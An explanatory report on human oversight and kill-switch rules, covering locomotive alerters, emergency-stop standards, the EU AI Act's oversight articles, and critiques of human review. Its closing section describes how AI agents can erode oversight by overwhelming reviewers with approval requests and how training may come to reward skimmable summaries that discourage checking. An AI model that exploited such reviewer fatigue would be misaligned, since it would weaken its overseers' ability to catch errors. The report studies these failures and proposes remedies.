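# Human-in-the-loop and kill-switch requirements for automated systems: what they guarantee and how they erode under economic pressure

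## What these rules require and how they weaken

Human-in-the-loop and kill-switch rules require that a person be able to stop an automated process, or that enough people be on hand to do so. They appear in statutes, union contracts, technical standards and company policies. They cover trains, factory machines, slaughter lines, trading software, self-driving cars, insurance decisions and, lately, frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Some of these rules require a person, some require a stop button, and many require both and treat them as the same thing. They are different, as a small device in the cab of American locomotives shows.

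### The alerter and the dead man's handle

The device, called an alerter, monitors the engineer's (the driver's) use of the controls, according to *Locomotive Alerters Resetting Without Direct Engineer Action* (2015), a notice from the Federal Railroad Administration, the US rail-safety regulator. If the engineer touches nothing for a set time, an alarm goes off in the cab. Moving a control or pressing a reset button restarts the timer. Otherwise, the alerter drops the engine to idle and applies the brakes (a "penalty application"). On one Union Pacific train, the alarm began with ten seconds of visual warning, followed by ten seconds of visual and audible warning that grew more intense, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *NTSB Meeting on 2014 Freight Trains' Collision* (2016).

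The set time depends on speed. The federal regulation, whose text FindLaw reproduces, sets it in seconds at 2,400 divided by the speed in miles per hour, give or take ten seconds. The result is 40 seconds at 60 mph and 53 seconds at 45 mph. At either speed, the train can travel about two-thirds of a mile without any sign of activity from the engineer before the alarm sounds, so the formula effectively sets a distance.

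An older device, the dead man's handle, is a lever or pedal that the driver must hold in place continuously. If the driver lets go, the power cuts out and the brakes come on. This works when the driver falls away from the controls, but it can fail when the driver slumps onto them. The alerter requires a new movement every minute or so, which an unconscious driver can't make.

An engineer can make the movement that resets an alerter without paying attention. After two freight trains collided at Sugar Valley, Georgia, in 1990, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, concluded that the engineer could have reset his alerter by reflex while asleep. The Federal Railroad Administration (2012) recounts this in the preamble to the rule that required alerters on freight locomotives running above 25 mph. The board later called for a "cognitive" alerter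 that could not be reset by reflex. The railroad administration wrote that its rule addressed the board's recommendations, but every reset in the rule is a movement of a handle, a switch or a button. Having to reset an alerter repeatedly may still help keep an engineer alert. At Anding, Mississippi, in 2005, a train without an alerter ran a red signal and four people died. An alerter would have gone off four or five times in the four minutes after the previous signal, and the board doubted that an engineer could reset it that often without becoming more aware.

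The alerter on the southbound train did nothing before a head-on collision at Hoxie, Arkansas, on 17 August 2014. The locomotive also had a horn sequencer, which repeats the long-long-short-long warning for road crossings after one press of a pedal. On that series of 40 locomotives, the wiring reset the alerter's timer at every blast. The NTSB's acting chairman, Christopher Hart, said in ISHN's *NTSB to railroad industry* that alerters were "acting from automated events as if they had been human inputs". The sequencer ran for about four minutes, and the regulator estimated that the alerter could otherwise have sounded and braked the train in two separate intervals. The trains collided 44 seconds after the horn stopped, nine seconds before the alerter's timer would have run out.

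NTSB's *Collision of Two Union Pacific Railroad Freight Trains* records that both members of the southbound crew had fallen asleep and that both died. The regulator said it could not tell whether an alarm would have saved them. The board named the sequencer as one of several contributing factors. It was more confident that a working positive train control system, which brakes a train automatically when the crew fails to, would have prevented the accident.

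Rules often fail to distinguish between having people present, giving them authority to stop the system, and having a mechanism that stops it if they fail to. A rule can guarantee any one of these without guaranteeing the others. The train at Hoxie had two crew members aboard, who had the authority to stop it without anyone's permission and were required to by the signals. But a feature that made it easier to sound the horn had disabled the mechanism for stopping the train if the crew failed to.

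### The terms

With a *human in the loop*, the system cannot act until a person approves the action. For example, software drafts the refusal of an insurance claim, and a doctor has to sign it before it goes out. With a *human on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene, as the safety driver does in a self-driving test car. With a *human out of the loop*, the system acts and nobody is ready to intervene, as when a spam filter deletes messages unseen.

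*Stop authority* is a person's recognised right to halt a process without first getting permission. A fairground operator has it if she can stop the ride without calling the owner. A *kill switch* is a technical means of stopping a system or cutting access to it, whoever holds it. The red button on a lathe is one, and so is a software supplier's ability to revoke a customer's access key. The term therefore covers both a switch held by the person in danger and one held by a supplier who may be a continent away. This distinction matters now that lawmakers have used the term in the AI Kill Switch Act.

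A *staffing mandate* sets a minimum number of people for an operation, such as the two-person train crew rule that survived a legal challenge in the Eleventh Circuit's *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026). An *automation ceiling* caps how fast, how widely or with how little supervision a machine may run. For example, OSHA, the US workplace-safety agency, describes a national standard that recommends an industrial robot's arm move no faster than 250 millimetres a second while someone is programming it. This limit gives a person standing near the arm more time to get clear or to stop it, but does not stop the arm by itself.

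### The emergency stop

ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (2015), is the international standard for emergency stops on machines. It defines an emergency stop as a function, triggered by a single human action, that averts or reduces hazards to people, the machine or work in progress. The stop must work at all times and override every other function of the machine, without disabling protections such as the release of a trapped person. Once someone has pressed it, the machine must stay stopped until someone deliberately resets it, and the reset must not restart the machine.

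The standard also requires a design that lets the operator press the button without having to consider the effects. An operator who has to work out whether a sudden halt will topple a load or trap a colleague will hesitate, so the designer has to work this out beforehand. But this only addresses the physical consequences, and an operator who expects trouble over lost output still has to weigh that before pressing the button.

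ISO 13850 treats the emergency stop as a complementary measure that must not replace guards and other safety functions. ISO (1996) already called it a backup. The stop works only if somebody sees the danger, is within reach of the button and presses it in time, whereas a fixed guard over a blade depends on none of that. ISO 13850 also exempts machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk.

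How the machine comes to rest is a separate matter. The electrical standard IEC 60204-1 has three stop categories, which the robot maker behind Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* summarises:

- Category 0 removes the power immediately.
- Category 1 brings the machine to rest under control and then removes the power.
- Category 2 brings the machine to rest under control and leaves the power on.

According to wenglor's *Stop Category*, a manufacturer's glossary, Category 0 and 1 stops may be used in an emergency, but Category 2 stops may not. A Category 0 stop cuts the power, but the machine can keep moving. A heavy saw blade coasts, and a freight train coasts much further, which is why an alerter applies the brakes as well as idling the engine. Leuze's *E-Stop*, from another manufacturer, distinguishes an emergency stop, which ends a dangerous movement, from an emergency off, which shuts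 down a flow of energy. A drive can stand still with its voltage on, so a "stopped" motor may be one that is no longer moving or one whose power is off.

### Five questions to put to any rule

Sterz and colleagues, as reported in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), argue that an effective human overseer needs causal power (the means to intervene), epistemic access (enough knowledge to recognise the risk), self-control, and fitting intentions (the motivation to do the job properly). Fatigue is one of the examples given of failing self-control, so the Hoxie crew fits the scheme well. But all four conditions describe the overseer, and they leave out the budget that pays for a stop and the inspector who checks whether the button works. Five questions cover the rule as well as the person.

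1. Who may stop the process? It could be the worker on the spot, a supervisor, a regulator or a distant supplier.
2. What triggers a stop? With an alerter it is the absence of movement. Elsewhere it is a measured threshold or somebody's judgement. Where it is judgement, the number to look for is the *catch rate*, the share of a machine's failures that the supervising person notices and stops in time. *Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows that it is wrong, lowers it.
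3. What exactly comes to a halt? ISO 13850 has a term for this, the span of control, meaning the section of machinery that a given button governs. A button may stop one conveyor while its neighbours keep running.
4. Who pays for the stop? The bill includes lost output, wages for people who mostly watch, and equipment.
5. Who checks that the power is real?

The alerter shows that a requirement for a stopping device can become law even when its estimated cost exceeds its benefit, though it helps to package it with measures that save money. In 2012 the Federal Railroad Administration estimated that requiring and testing alerters would cost about $4.5 million over twenty years, and that the benefit from fewer accidents would be about $2.3 million. The requirement was part of a package of locomotive rules with an estimated $385 million in benefits, of which $378 million came from letting railways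 carry out periodic inspections less often.

The regulation requires a test before a train leaves its first terminal, which consists of letting the clock run out to see whether the brakes come on. This is a good test because it covers every step from silence to braking, but it would have missed the fault at Hoxie. A locomotive with that wiring passes as long as nobody sounds the horn during the test. Herrmann's *Technical Bulletin MP&E 18-01* now gives federal inspectors guidance on this point, which covers requiring a manual reset to restart the clock.

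### Four routes by which a rule weakens

A rule can weaken in four ways: someone raises its limit or repeals it, a regulator waives it for some, someone narrows its scope or delays its start, or it stays in place but stops having any effect. These categories are this report's own. Here, "weakens" means that a rule demands or achieves less than it once did or was meant to. Sometimes this leaves no one worse off.

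The 2012 locomotive rule changed a limit by lengthening the interval between periodic inspections from 92 to 184 days for locomotives whose computers diagnose their own faults. The change began as a *waiver*, a regulator's permission for a named party to depart from a rule that still binds others. BNSF, one of the largest freight railways, received it in 2009. The regulator collected data and inspected locomotives jointly with the company, judged that safety had not suffered, and then gave the longer interval to every railway with similar locomotives. By then manufacturers were recommending 184 days, and seals, wiring and lubricants had improved, so loosening the rule looks sensible. The case also shows that a waiver can be a trial for changing the rule itself, so the quality of the evidence gathered under it matters a good deal.

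A rule's start date can determine whether it covers a particular accident. The alerter rule, which forbade automatic systems from resetting an alerter, applied to new locomotives from June 2013 but to older ones only from January 2017. An automatic system did reset an alerter at Hoxie in August 2014, but the locomotives were more than twenty years old, so the ban did not yet cover them.

*Hollowing out* is the loss of a rule's effect while its text is unchanged, as when reviewers approve cases unread. Hoxie also provides a mechanical example. Even before the new rule applied to old locomotives, federal law required any alerter on board to work as intended, and the regulator had cited railways for alerters that did not. The locomotive at Hoxie had an alerter, but a wire from the horn defeated it, leaving the legal requirement without effect. Nothing in the record suggests that anyone intended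 this. Unlike repeals, waivers and delays, which generally leave a dated public document, hollowing out leaves none. At Hoxie, it took a fatal collision and an event recorder to reveal the problem.

### Four views of what the rules are worth

Supporters of these rules argue that a person with the authority and means to stop a machine will catch failures its designers didn't foresee, and that the law should require such a person. Critics respond that the rules mostly give false assurance, because people are poor at supervising machines and end up taking the blame for what they miss. Others would remove the person wherever the machine does better alone, arguing that a slow or tired human adds errors. Some think this debate hardly matters, because competition will push people out of the process regardless of the rules.

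## The case for requiring a person who can stop the machine

Supporters of these rules give four main reasons for keeping a person in charge of a machine. A person can handle situations the designers never thought of, catch the machine's errors, be held responsible for the outcome, and reverse a bad decision for the people it affects. These reasons don't all support the same rule. An emergency calls for someone on the spot, whereas an official in another city can reverse a loan refusal weeks later.

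### Situations the designers did not foresee

Designers can only prepare a machine for the failures they have thought of. The Brotherhood of Locomotive Engineers and Trainmen, a US rail union, applies this reasoning to the two-person crew rule. The union says the Eleventh Circuit voted two to one to uphold the Federal Railroad Administration's finding that a second crew member adds redundancy. That person can spot and correct errors, troubleshoot, respond to emergencies, and guard against the effects of a lone crew member's fatigue or sudden illness. The engineer controls the train's movement, while the conductor has separate duties, including handling communications and unusual operating conditions.

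Neither side is neutral, since the union wants to protect its members' jobs and the railways that challenged the rule want to limit wage costs. The regulator's list of what a second person can do is plausible, but it doesn't cover how often they do it.

Faas and colleagues give a similar reason for human oversight of AI. People can act as a fallback when a system malfunctions, and they can notice inaccurate or discriminatory outputs. Recital 73 of the EU's AI Act, in the preamble explaining the law's purpose, says that, where appropriate, systems should have "in-built operational constraints that cannot be overridden by the system itself" and respond to their human operators, and that overseers should have the competence, training and authority for the job.

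The crash at Hoxie, where both crew members fell asleep, complicates the redundancy argument. Two people who work the same night are likely to get tired at the same time. How much a second check helps depends heavily on whether the two checkers fail together.

### The arithmetic of a second check

Suppose a machine decides a million cases and errs once in 1,000, which makes 1,000 errors. A reviewer who catches nine errors in ten stops 900 of them and lets 100 through. The error rate has fallen from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000. In general:

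errors that get through = machine's error rate × (1 − catch rate)

Here that is 1/1,000 × (1 − 0.9) = 1/10,000. A reviewer who gets one case in ten wrong makes errors a hundred times as often as the machine, yet adding that reviewer cuts the overall error rate to a tenth of what it was. A second reviewer of the same quality would bring it down to one in 100,000.

The condition is that the reviewer must be no more likely to err on cases the machine gets wrong than on other cases. Suppose 100,000 of the million cases are hard, perhaps because the documents are barely legible. A reviewer working alone gets 55% of the hard cases and 5% of the easy ones wrong, or one in ten overall. If the machine's 1,000 errors are spread evenly across all cases, 100 are in hard cases and 900 in easy ones. The reviewer then misses 55 errors in the hard cases and 45 in the easy ones, the same total of 100 as before.

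But the machine probably makes more errors on illegible documents too. If 900 of its errors are in hard cases, the reviewer misses 495 of those and 5 of the other 100, so 500 errors get through, or one in 2,000. The reviewer is as competent and diligent as before, but now cuts the error rate by a factor of two instead of ten.

Automation bias can reduce the benefit further. A reviewer who approves everything leaves the rate at its original one in 1,000.

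The calculation also leaves out correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly overturns. If the reviewer overturns one in 1,000 of the machine's 999,000 correct decisions, that adds 999 errors, more than the 900 caught. These errors matter less where the reviewer can only halt the process, because stopping a train needlessly usually causes a delay, while overturning a correct diagnosis may leave a patient untreated.

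The argument from redundancy is sound, but a rule can't get the benefit just by adding people. The person's errors need to have different causes from the machine's. It would help if the person had information the machine lacks, or judged the case before seeing the machine's answer.

### Someone to answer and someone to appeal to

Nobody can sack or cross-examine a machine. Faas and colleagues give this as the ethical reason for oversight, which they say ensures accountability and preserves human judgment in decisions that affect people's lives. A named person who must answer for a decision also has a reason to look at it properly. But the company that runs the machine can be liable without any such person, so accountability alone doesn't show that someone has to approve each case. Holding the overseer responsible is fair only if they had the time, information and power to act differently.

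When a system wrongly rejects someone's application, knowing who is responsible helps the applicant little unless the responsible person can change the result. In *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, the researcher Cornelia Kutterer suggests that companies look to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 of the GDPR already gives people a right to human intervention in some fully automated decisions.

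I think the argument from appeals is the strongest of the four when the harm can be undone. An appeal brings new information, such as an applicant pointing out that the software misread a payslip, so the person who hears it is less likely to repeat the machine's mistake. Appeals also focus reviewers' limited time on disputed cases. But an appeal can't help someone a machine has already injured, and people can appeal only if they know there is a decision to contest.

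### Article 14, clause by clause

Article 14 of the AI Act is the fullest legal form of this case. It applies to "high-risk" systems. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) summarises these as uses covered by Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring, education, policing and migration, and AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices, toys and lifts. The Act distinguishes the *provider*, generally the organisation that develops a system, from the *deployer*, which uses it.

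Mondaq's *EU AI Act* reports that under the European Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement doesn't affect whether a system is classified as high-risk, so a company can't avoid the category by putting a person at the end of the process. Human oversight is one of the duties that come with the classification.

In the European Commission's consolidated text, *Article 14* of the EU AI Act requires providers to design systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, in particular risks that persist despite the Act's other requirements. This makes the overseer a backstop, much as ISO 13850 treats the emergency stop. Oversight measures must match the system's risk, autonomy and context. The provider can build them into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or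 do both.

Paragraph 4 lists what the provider must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it well enough to detect and deal with anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation, or interrupt it through a "stop" button "or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

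This list covers two of the four conditions that Sterz and colleagues proposed for an effective overseer: the means to intervene and the knowledge to tell when to do so. Apart from the clause on automation bias, it does not address overseers' alertness or motivation.

The stop clause is much looser than ISO 13850, since it doesn't require a single action, priority over the machine's other functions or a deliberate reset. A "similar procedure" could be a second button, but it might also be a phone call to whoever runs the servers, provided that the system ends up in a safe state. A safe state is also less clear for software than for a saw. Halting a program that ranks job applicants doesn't restore the candidates it has already rejected, so the power to reverse an output matters as much as a stop button.

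The clause on automation bias requires that the system enable overseers to remain aware of the bias, but it doesn't require anyone to measure the bias or keep it below a set level.

Paragraph 5 sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. The deployer may not act or make a decision based on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This is the only part of Article 14 that expressly puts humans in the loop, since the rest could be met by a person who watches and can intervene.

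The rule also writes the redundancy argument into law, and the word "separately" requires the two checks to be independent. If the system wrongly matches one face in 1,000 and each checker catches nine errors in ten, one face in 100,000 will still be wrongly matched. Two people looking at the same blurred image will do worse, because they are likely to make the same mistakes. The requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Police and border forces are obvious users of this technology, so the strictest rule in the article may not apply where a false match could lead to someone being detained.

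### What Article 26 asks of the deployer

A provider can supply a stop button, but it can't make another company employ someone competent to press it, so that duty falls on deployers. The text on the European Commission's *Article 26* page requires them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support". The authority requirement matters because an overseer who understands the system perfectly may still need a sales manager's permission to switch it off.

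Deployers must also monitor the system. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and tell the provider or distributor and the relevant authority without undue delay. This duty to stop the system goes further than a power to stop it. Banks and other financial institutions meet the monitoring duty by following their own sector's governance rules.

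Two less prominent duties support accountability and reversal. Deployers must keep the automatic system logs that they control for at least six months. These logs could help an inspector find out whether anyone was paying attention. Deployers must also tell people when an Annex III system makes or helps make decisions about them, because few could ask for a reversal without knowing this.

### What the two articles leave open

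Neither article sets a minimum time per case, a maximum number of systems per person or a required catch rate, and the only number of overseers specified is two, for biometric matches. If a deployer gives one well-trained employee, with full authority to overrule the machine, 2,000 cases to review in an eight-hour day, the employee has 14.4 seconds for each. A court might decide that this isn't effective oversight, but no figure in the text rules it out.

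This vagueness is defensible, because the same article covers exam grading, border checks and lifts, and no single staffing number would suit them all. But Article 26 also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when they carry out the oversight measures. The organisation that pays the overseers therefore decides how many to hire, within the limits of the provider's instructions and what a regulator later accepts as effective.

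The American rail rule has roughly the opposite problem from the AI Act, which specifies the overseer's qualities but mostly not how many overseers there must be. The rail rule generally requires two people per train, and the union BLET complains that a number alone isn't enough. Its president, Mark Wallace, distinguishes between "protecting a number and protecting the qualified professionals who perform the work". The union wants Congress to require a certified engineer and a certified conductor. An inspector can count two people in a cab in a few seconds, but checking for competence, authority and support takes much longer and leaves more room for argument.

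*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that inspectors could check documentation, cybersecurity or accuracy against standards and quality thresholds, but that the effective human oversight required by Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't lend itself to traditional compliance tests. The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) warns that deployers and the public may rely too much on a system because they assume human operators will inevitably catch any anomaly. It adds that rules built on simplistic assumptions about oversight may leave providers and deployers with unclear or insufficiently detailed obligations.

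### The postponement to 2027 and 2028

Articles 14 and 26 don't bind anyone yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start of the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in Annex I products.

The legislators delayed the date because the technical standards and the national authorities that would enforce the law were behind schedule. They argued that keeping the old date risked a significant and unjustified increase in the cost of compliance, and that the changes wouldn't reduce the level of protection. William Fry's *EU publishes draft guidelines on classification of high risk AI systems* calls the delay defensible because the means of enforcement weren't ready, but says that it sends companies a mixed signal.

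One argument against the delay is that people whom these systems assess go without the protection for longer. Another comes from the Act's transitional rule, which exempts a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin unless its design later changes significantly. The Omnibus explains that this exemption applies to a whole type and model, so a company can go on selling new copies of an old design. A recruitment program launched in November 2027 could therefore remain exempt from Article 14 for as long as its design stays much the same. The delay allows more systems to qualify for the exemption and gives developers a reason to launch early, though systems intended for public authorities come under a separate provision.

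The Omnibus left the wording of Article 14 unchanged but altered some of the law around it. The AI Act used to require companies to ensure that staff working with AI understood it sufficiently. Companies must now take measures to support that understanding, but they don't have to guarantee any specific level of it. Article 26 still requires training for overseers. The Commission must also specify where existing product law protects people at least as well as the AI Act, and may then limit the Act's requirements there, including those in Article 14. AI in machinery moves to the separate machinery regulation, to which the Commission must add corresponding requirements that apply by 2 August 2028.

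Legal 500 points out that the Omnibus doesn't tie the new dates to the publication of standards, so the duties will begin even if the standards are late again.

### Standards and guidance still in preparation

A harmonised standard turns a legal requirement into technical specifications. Once the EU cites one in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the matching part of the law. The first such standard for the AI Act is EN 18286, which CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced in July. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026. But it covers quality management, and its presumption applies to Article 17, as Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) notes, not to Article 14, which requires human oversight.

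The draft standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, came out in August. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German standards body's entry for it, gives 7 October 2026 as the end of the comment period. The contents list DIN published suggests that the drafters have noticed several of the gaps in the Act. It has clauses on the time available to react, overload, testing for automation bias, and keeping the reviewers of biometric matches independent of each other or of the system. No heading mentions staff numbers or a required catch rate.

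The draft also addresses cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible, and it permits oversight by retrospective review as well as by continuous monitoring and responses to alerts. Retrospective review can support accountability and reversal, but it can't stop an action the system has already taken. A standard that accepts it for fast systems would therefore keep two of the four arguments for a human and give up much of the other two.

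The Commission's guidance is at an earlier stage. In May 2026 it opened a consultation on draft guidelines about which systems count as high-risk, with comments due by 23 June, as Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) reported. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) state that further guidelines will cover the requirements and the obligations of providers and deployers. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what "effectively" means in Article 14. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, has issued its own guideline on Article 14.

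## The case that human oversight rules give false assurance

Article 14 of the AI Act rests on the assumption that people can oversee a high-risk system effectively if they have the right tools, training and authority. Critics think this is mostly false, and that a rule based on it can do harm because an organisation can point to the human overseer to justify using a system that isn't good enough.

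### A survey of 41 policies

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, collected 41 documents from around the world that call for people to oversee algorithms in government. Of these, 23 were laws or bills, eight were policy guidance, and ten concerned risk-scoring tools in American criminal justice and child welfare. He sorted them by the principle each one emphasised, from the least demanding to the most:

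- Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Twelve of these give people a right to have a human look at the decision afterwards.
- Fourteen stress human discretion. Canada's directive on automated decisions, for instance, requires a human to make the final decision where the effect on people is likely to be high.
- Seven require "meaningful" human input. None defines the term precisely, but they suggest that reviewers must be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works and weigh all the relevant information themselves.

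Green then compared each approach with published research on how people work with algorithms. Restrictions on "solely" automated decisions are easy to evade because, read literally, they don't apply if a human has even a token role. They also don't cover many of the most disputed cases, because in courts and child welfare a person usually makes the final decision already.

A right to later review helps only people who know about it and have the means to use it, and the decision has already harmed them by the time they do. Green adds that reviewers are bad at telling good algorithmic judgments from poor ones. But that evidence comes from people deciding whether to override a recommendation. Someone who appeals brings new information, so the finding may not fully apply to appeals.

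Green argues that giving people discretion to override algorithms works little better. Judges in several US jurisdictions frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants and detained them instead, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white ones with the same risk score. Staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, however, overrode many of the errors of a child-welfare tool. Green cites this as evidence that discretion can help, but thinks most of the research suggests otherwise.

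Explanations and training do not guarantee "meaningful" human input. Explanations of an algorithm's output have led people to trust it more even when it was wrong, and training reduces automation bias without eliminating it.

### Cover for flawed systems

Green's second claim is that these rules make flawed systems look acceptable and shift the blame for them onto their operators. One of his main examples is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested within two years. The Wisconsin Supreme Court doubted the tool's accuracy and fairness but let judges consult its score as long as they kept their discretion and received a list of concerns about the tool. It upheld Loomis's sentence because it found that the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score.

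Green finds the court's reliance on judges' discretion circular. There is no reason to use the score unless it may change a sentence, so the court had to decide whether the score was good enough for that, and it could not do so by pointing to judges' discretion.

On blame, he describes how Detroit police arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The three companies behind the system blamed its operators. The police chief blamed sloppy detective work, though he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective faced discipline, but the people who chose the system were not held accountable in the same way.

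This second claim is harder to establish than the first. Green gives good evidence that officials and vendors cite human discretion when they defend these tools, but a survey of policies can't show whether they would have dropped the tools without that defence.

### Approval before adoption

Green proposes "institutional oversight", which puts the main check before an agency adopts a system. He doesn't conclude that algorithms should run unsupervised or that governments should never use them.

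In the first stage, the agency writes a report justifying the algorithm. Some uses would be banned altogether, and he would include police facial recognition among them. For the rest, the algorithm's role depends on how much individual judgement the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the decision needs little judgement and the algorithm has passed rigorous tests, it can decide mostly alone, and too much human involvement could make the results worse. If the decision needs a lot of judgement and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. In mixed cases, people decide by default, and the algorithm is used only where research shows that it helps.

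If the agency wants people to oversee the algorithm, it must produce evidence that they can. Green suggests running laboratory experiments first with lay people, which is quick, and then with the staff who would do the job. After adoption, the agency would keep monitoring, for instance by checking overrides for racial disparities.

In the second stage, the agency publishes the report and cannot use the algorithm until the public or a democratically accountable body approves it. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a procedure like this for surveillance technology. City departments report on the proposed use and its likely effects, the report is discussed at a public meeting, and the city council accepts or rejects the plan.

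None of the 41 policies required testing people and the algorithm together before deployment, so such a requirement would be a real change. One weakness is that the agency that wants the tool also writes the case for it. Another is that a short trial can't show how years of supervising a machine affect a person's skill, so a lot depends on monitoring after deployment.

### The ironies of automation

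The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described that loss of skill in "Ironies of Automation" (1983). Her central irony, as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) summarise it in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, is that the more an automated system can do, the more its operator's skills and awareness of the situation decline. Someone who runs a process by hand practises all day and knows what state it is in. Once a machine takes over the routine work, that practice stops. The machine hands back control when it meets a problem it can't deal with, which is likely to be harder than the operator's old work. A better machine fails less often, so the operator gets even less practice.

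Green adds that organisations usually buy these systems because they outperform people, then ask the same people to check the results. Judging whether a prediction is sound can be harder than making one.

Suppose a machine fails 20 times a year and a practiced operator catches 18 of the failures, so two get through. Engineers then improve the machine until it fails only twice a year. The operator, now out of practice, catches half of the failures, so one gets through. The system is safer than before, and it would be no worse even if the operator caught nothing. But a regulator who assumed the catch rate was still 90% would expect one missed failure every five years, when there is one every year.

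So Bainbridge's argument is compatible with automation making things safer. It mainly undermines safety cases that treat the operator's skill as fixed.

### Moral crumple zones

An operator who fails at this task may still take the blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such operators to a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. In a *moral crumple zone*, the nearest operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technological system. She opens with the safety driver in the 2018 Uber crash, and one of her fullest cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979.

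Two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally stopped the flow of secondary cooling water. The reactor shut itself down, as designed. Then a pressure-relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. Backup pipes couldn't replace it, because someone had left valves closed after a test two days earlier. The operators had no direct reading of the water level and inferred it from the level in another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they switched off the remaining emergency pumps. The reactor went without adequate cooling for more than 16 hours, and over a third of the uranium core melted.

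Elish accepts that the workers' actions led to the accident and made it worse, but objects that the public account mostly stopped there. Within two weeks a *Los Angeles Times* headline read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". The pipe had been causing trouble for weeks, and managers had chosen not to shut down the reactor. Workers also had instructions to test valves in a way that cut corners and saved money. The accident is also a problem for supporters of stop authority, because the operators used theirs to halt the pumps that were protecting the core.

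Much of her evidence for misplaced blame at Three Mile Island is press coverage. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes a case with legal consequences. In 2017 the destroyer USS John McCain collided with another ship, killing ten sailors. The crew had lost track of which station was steering, and neither helmsman realised this because the notice on the display was too small. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the same navigation system on its destroyers.

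Supporters of oversight hope that people will look at a decision more carefully if they must answer for it. That may depend on whether they have a real choice. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to a drone crash, than those who had one.

### Nine purposes for one person

Crootof and colleagues list nine purposes a human in the loop can serve, and argue that lawmakers who require one rarely specify which they intend. The human may be there to correct errors, act as a backstop in an emergency, give reasons for a decision, or protect the dignity of the people it affects. The human may also be there to bear liability, show that something has been done, slow the process down, preserve a job, or connect the system to its users.

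Each purpose needs a different test. A reviewer whose purpose is to slow the process can succeed without catching any errors. A second train crew member preserves a job just by being employed, but has to be competent to help in an emergency. If a law doesn't state the purpose, an inspector can't tell whether the person is achieving it.

The list also limits how far Green's findings apply. His evidence is mainly about whether people improve decisions, but someone might reasonably want a human to decide on their parole even if the decision would be no more accurate.

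Crootof and colleagues also warn of the "MABA-MABA trap", named after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers add a human to a machine and expect the strengths of both, but they can end up with a slow process in which the machine's inflexibility stops the person from using judgement. Crootof and colleagues propose regulating the whole human-machine system.

### Overseeing AI agents

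Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. They claim that overseeing such agents wears down the abilities that oversight requires. Users have to pursue their own goal and monitor the agent at the same time. The agent produces plans and actions faster than they can read them, and keeps asking for permission until they stop paying attention to what they approve. They also do less of the underlying work themselves, so they get worse at recognising when the agent has done it badly.

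They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers use people's approvals to train and evaluate AI systems. If tired overseers approve whatever reads smoothly, training will reward confident, simplified summaries that are easy to skim. Those summaries make careful checking less likely, so the next round of approvals will be less reliable.

The paper proposes six groups of remedies, with examples such as these:

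- Overseers record their own decision before they see the agent's recommendation.
- The agent asks for approval only where a decision needs human judgement, and presents related actions together.
- Employers plant known errors in the agent's output, or watch for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same.
- Overseers regularly do the underlying task without AI.
- Employers enforce breaks, rotate staff and divide long tasks into shifts.
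- The overseer doesn't benefit from approving the output and has no production target that discourages scrutiny.

Planting errors would let an employer estimate the share of errors an overseer catches, a figure Article 14 doesn't require. If an employer plants 50 errors and the overseer catches 30, the estimated catch rate is 60%, provided the planted errors resemble real ones. Mitchell and colleagues concede that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance and that people may learn to game the measure.

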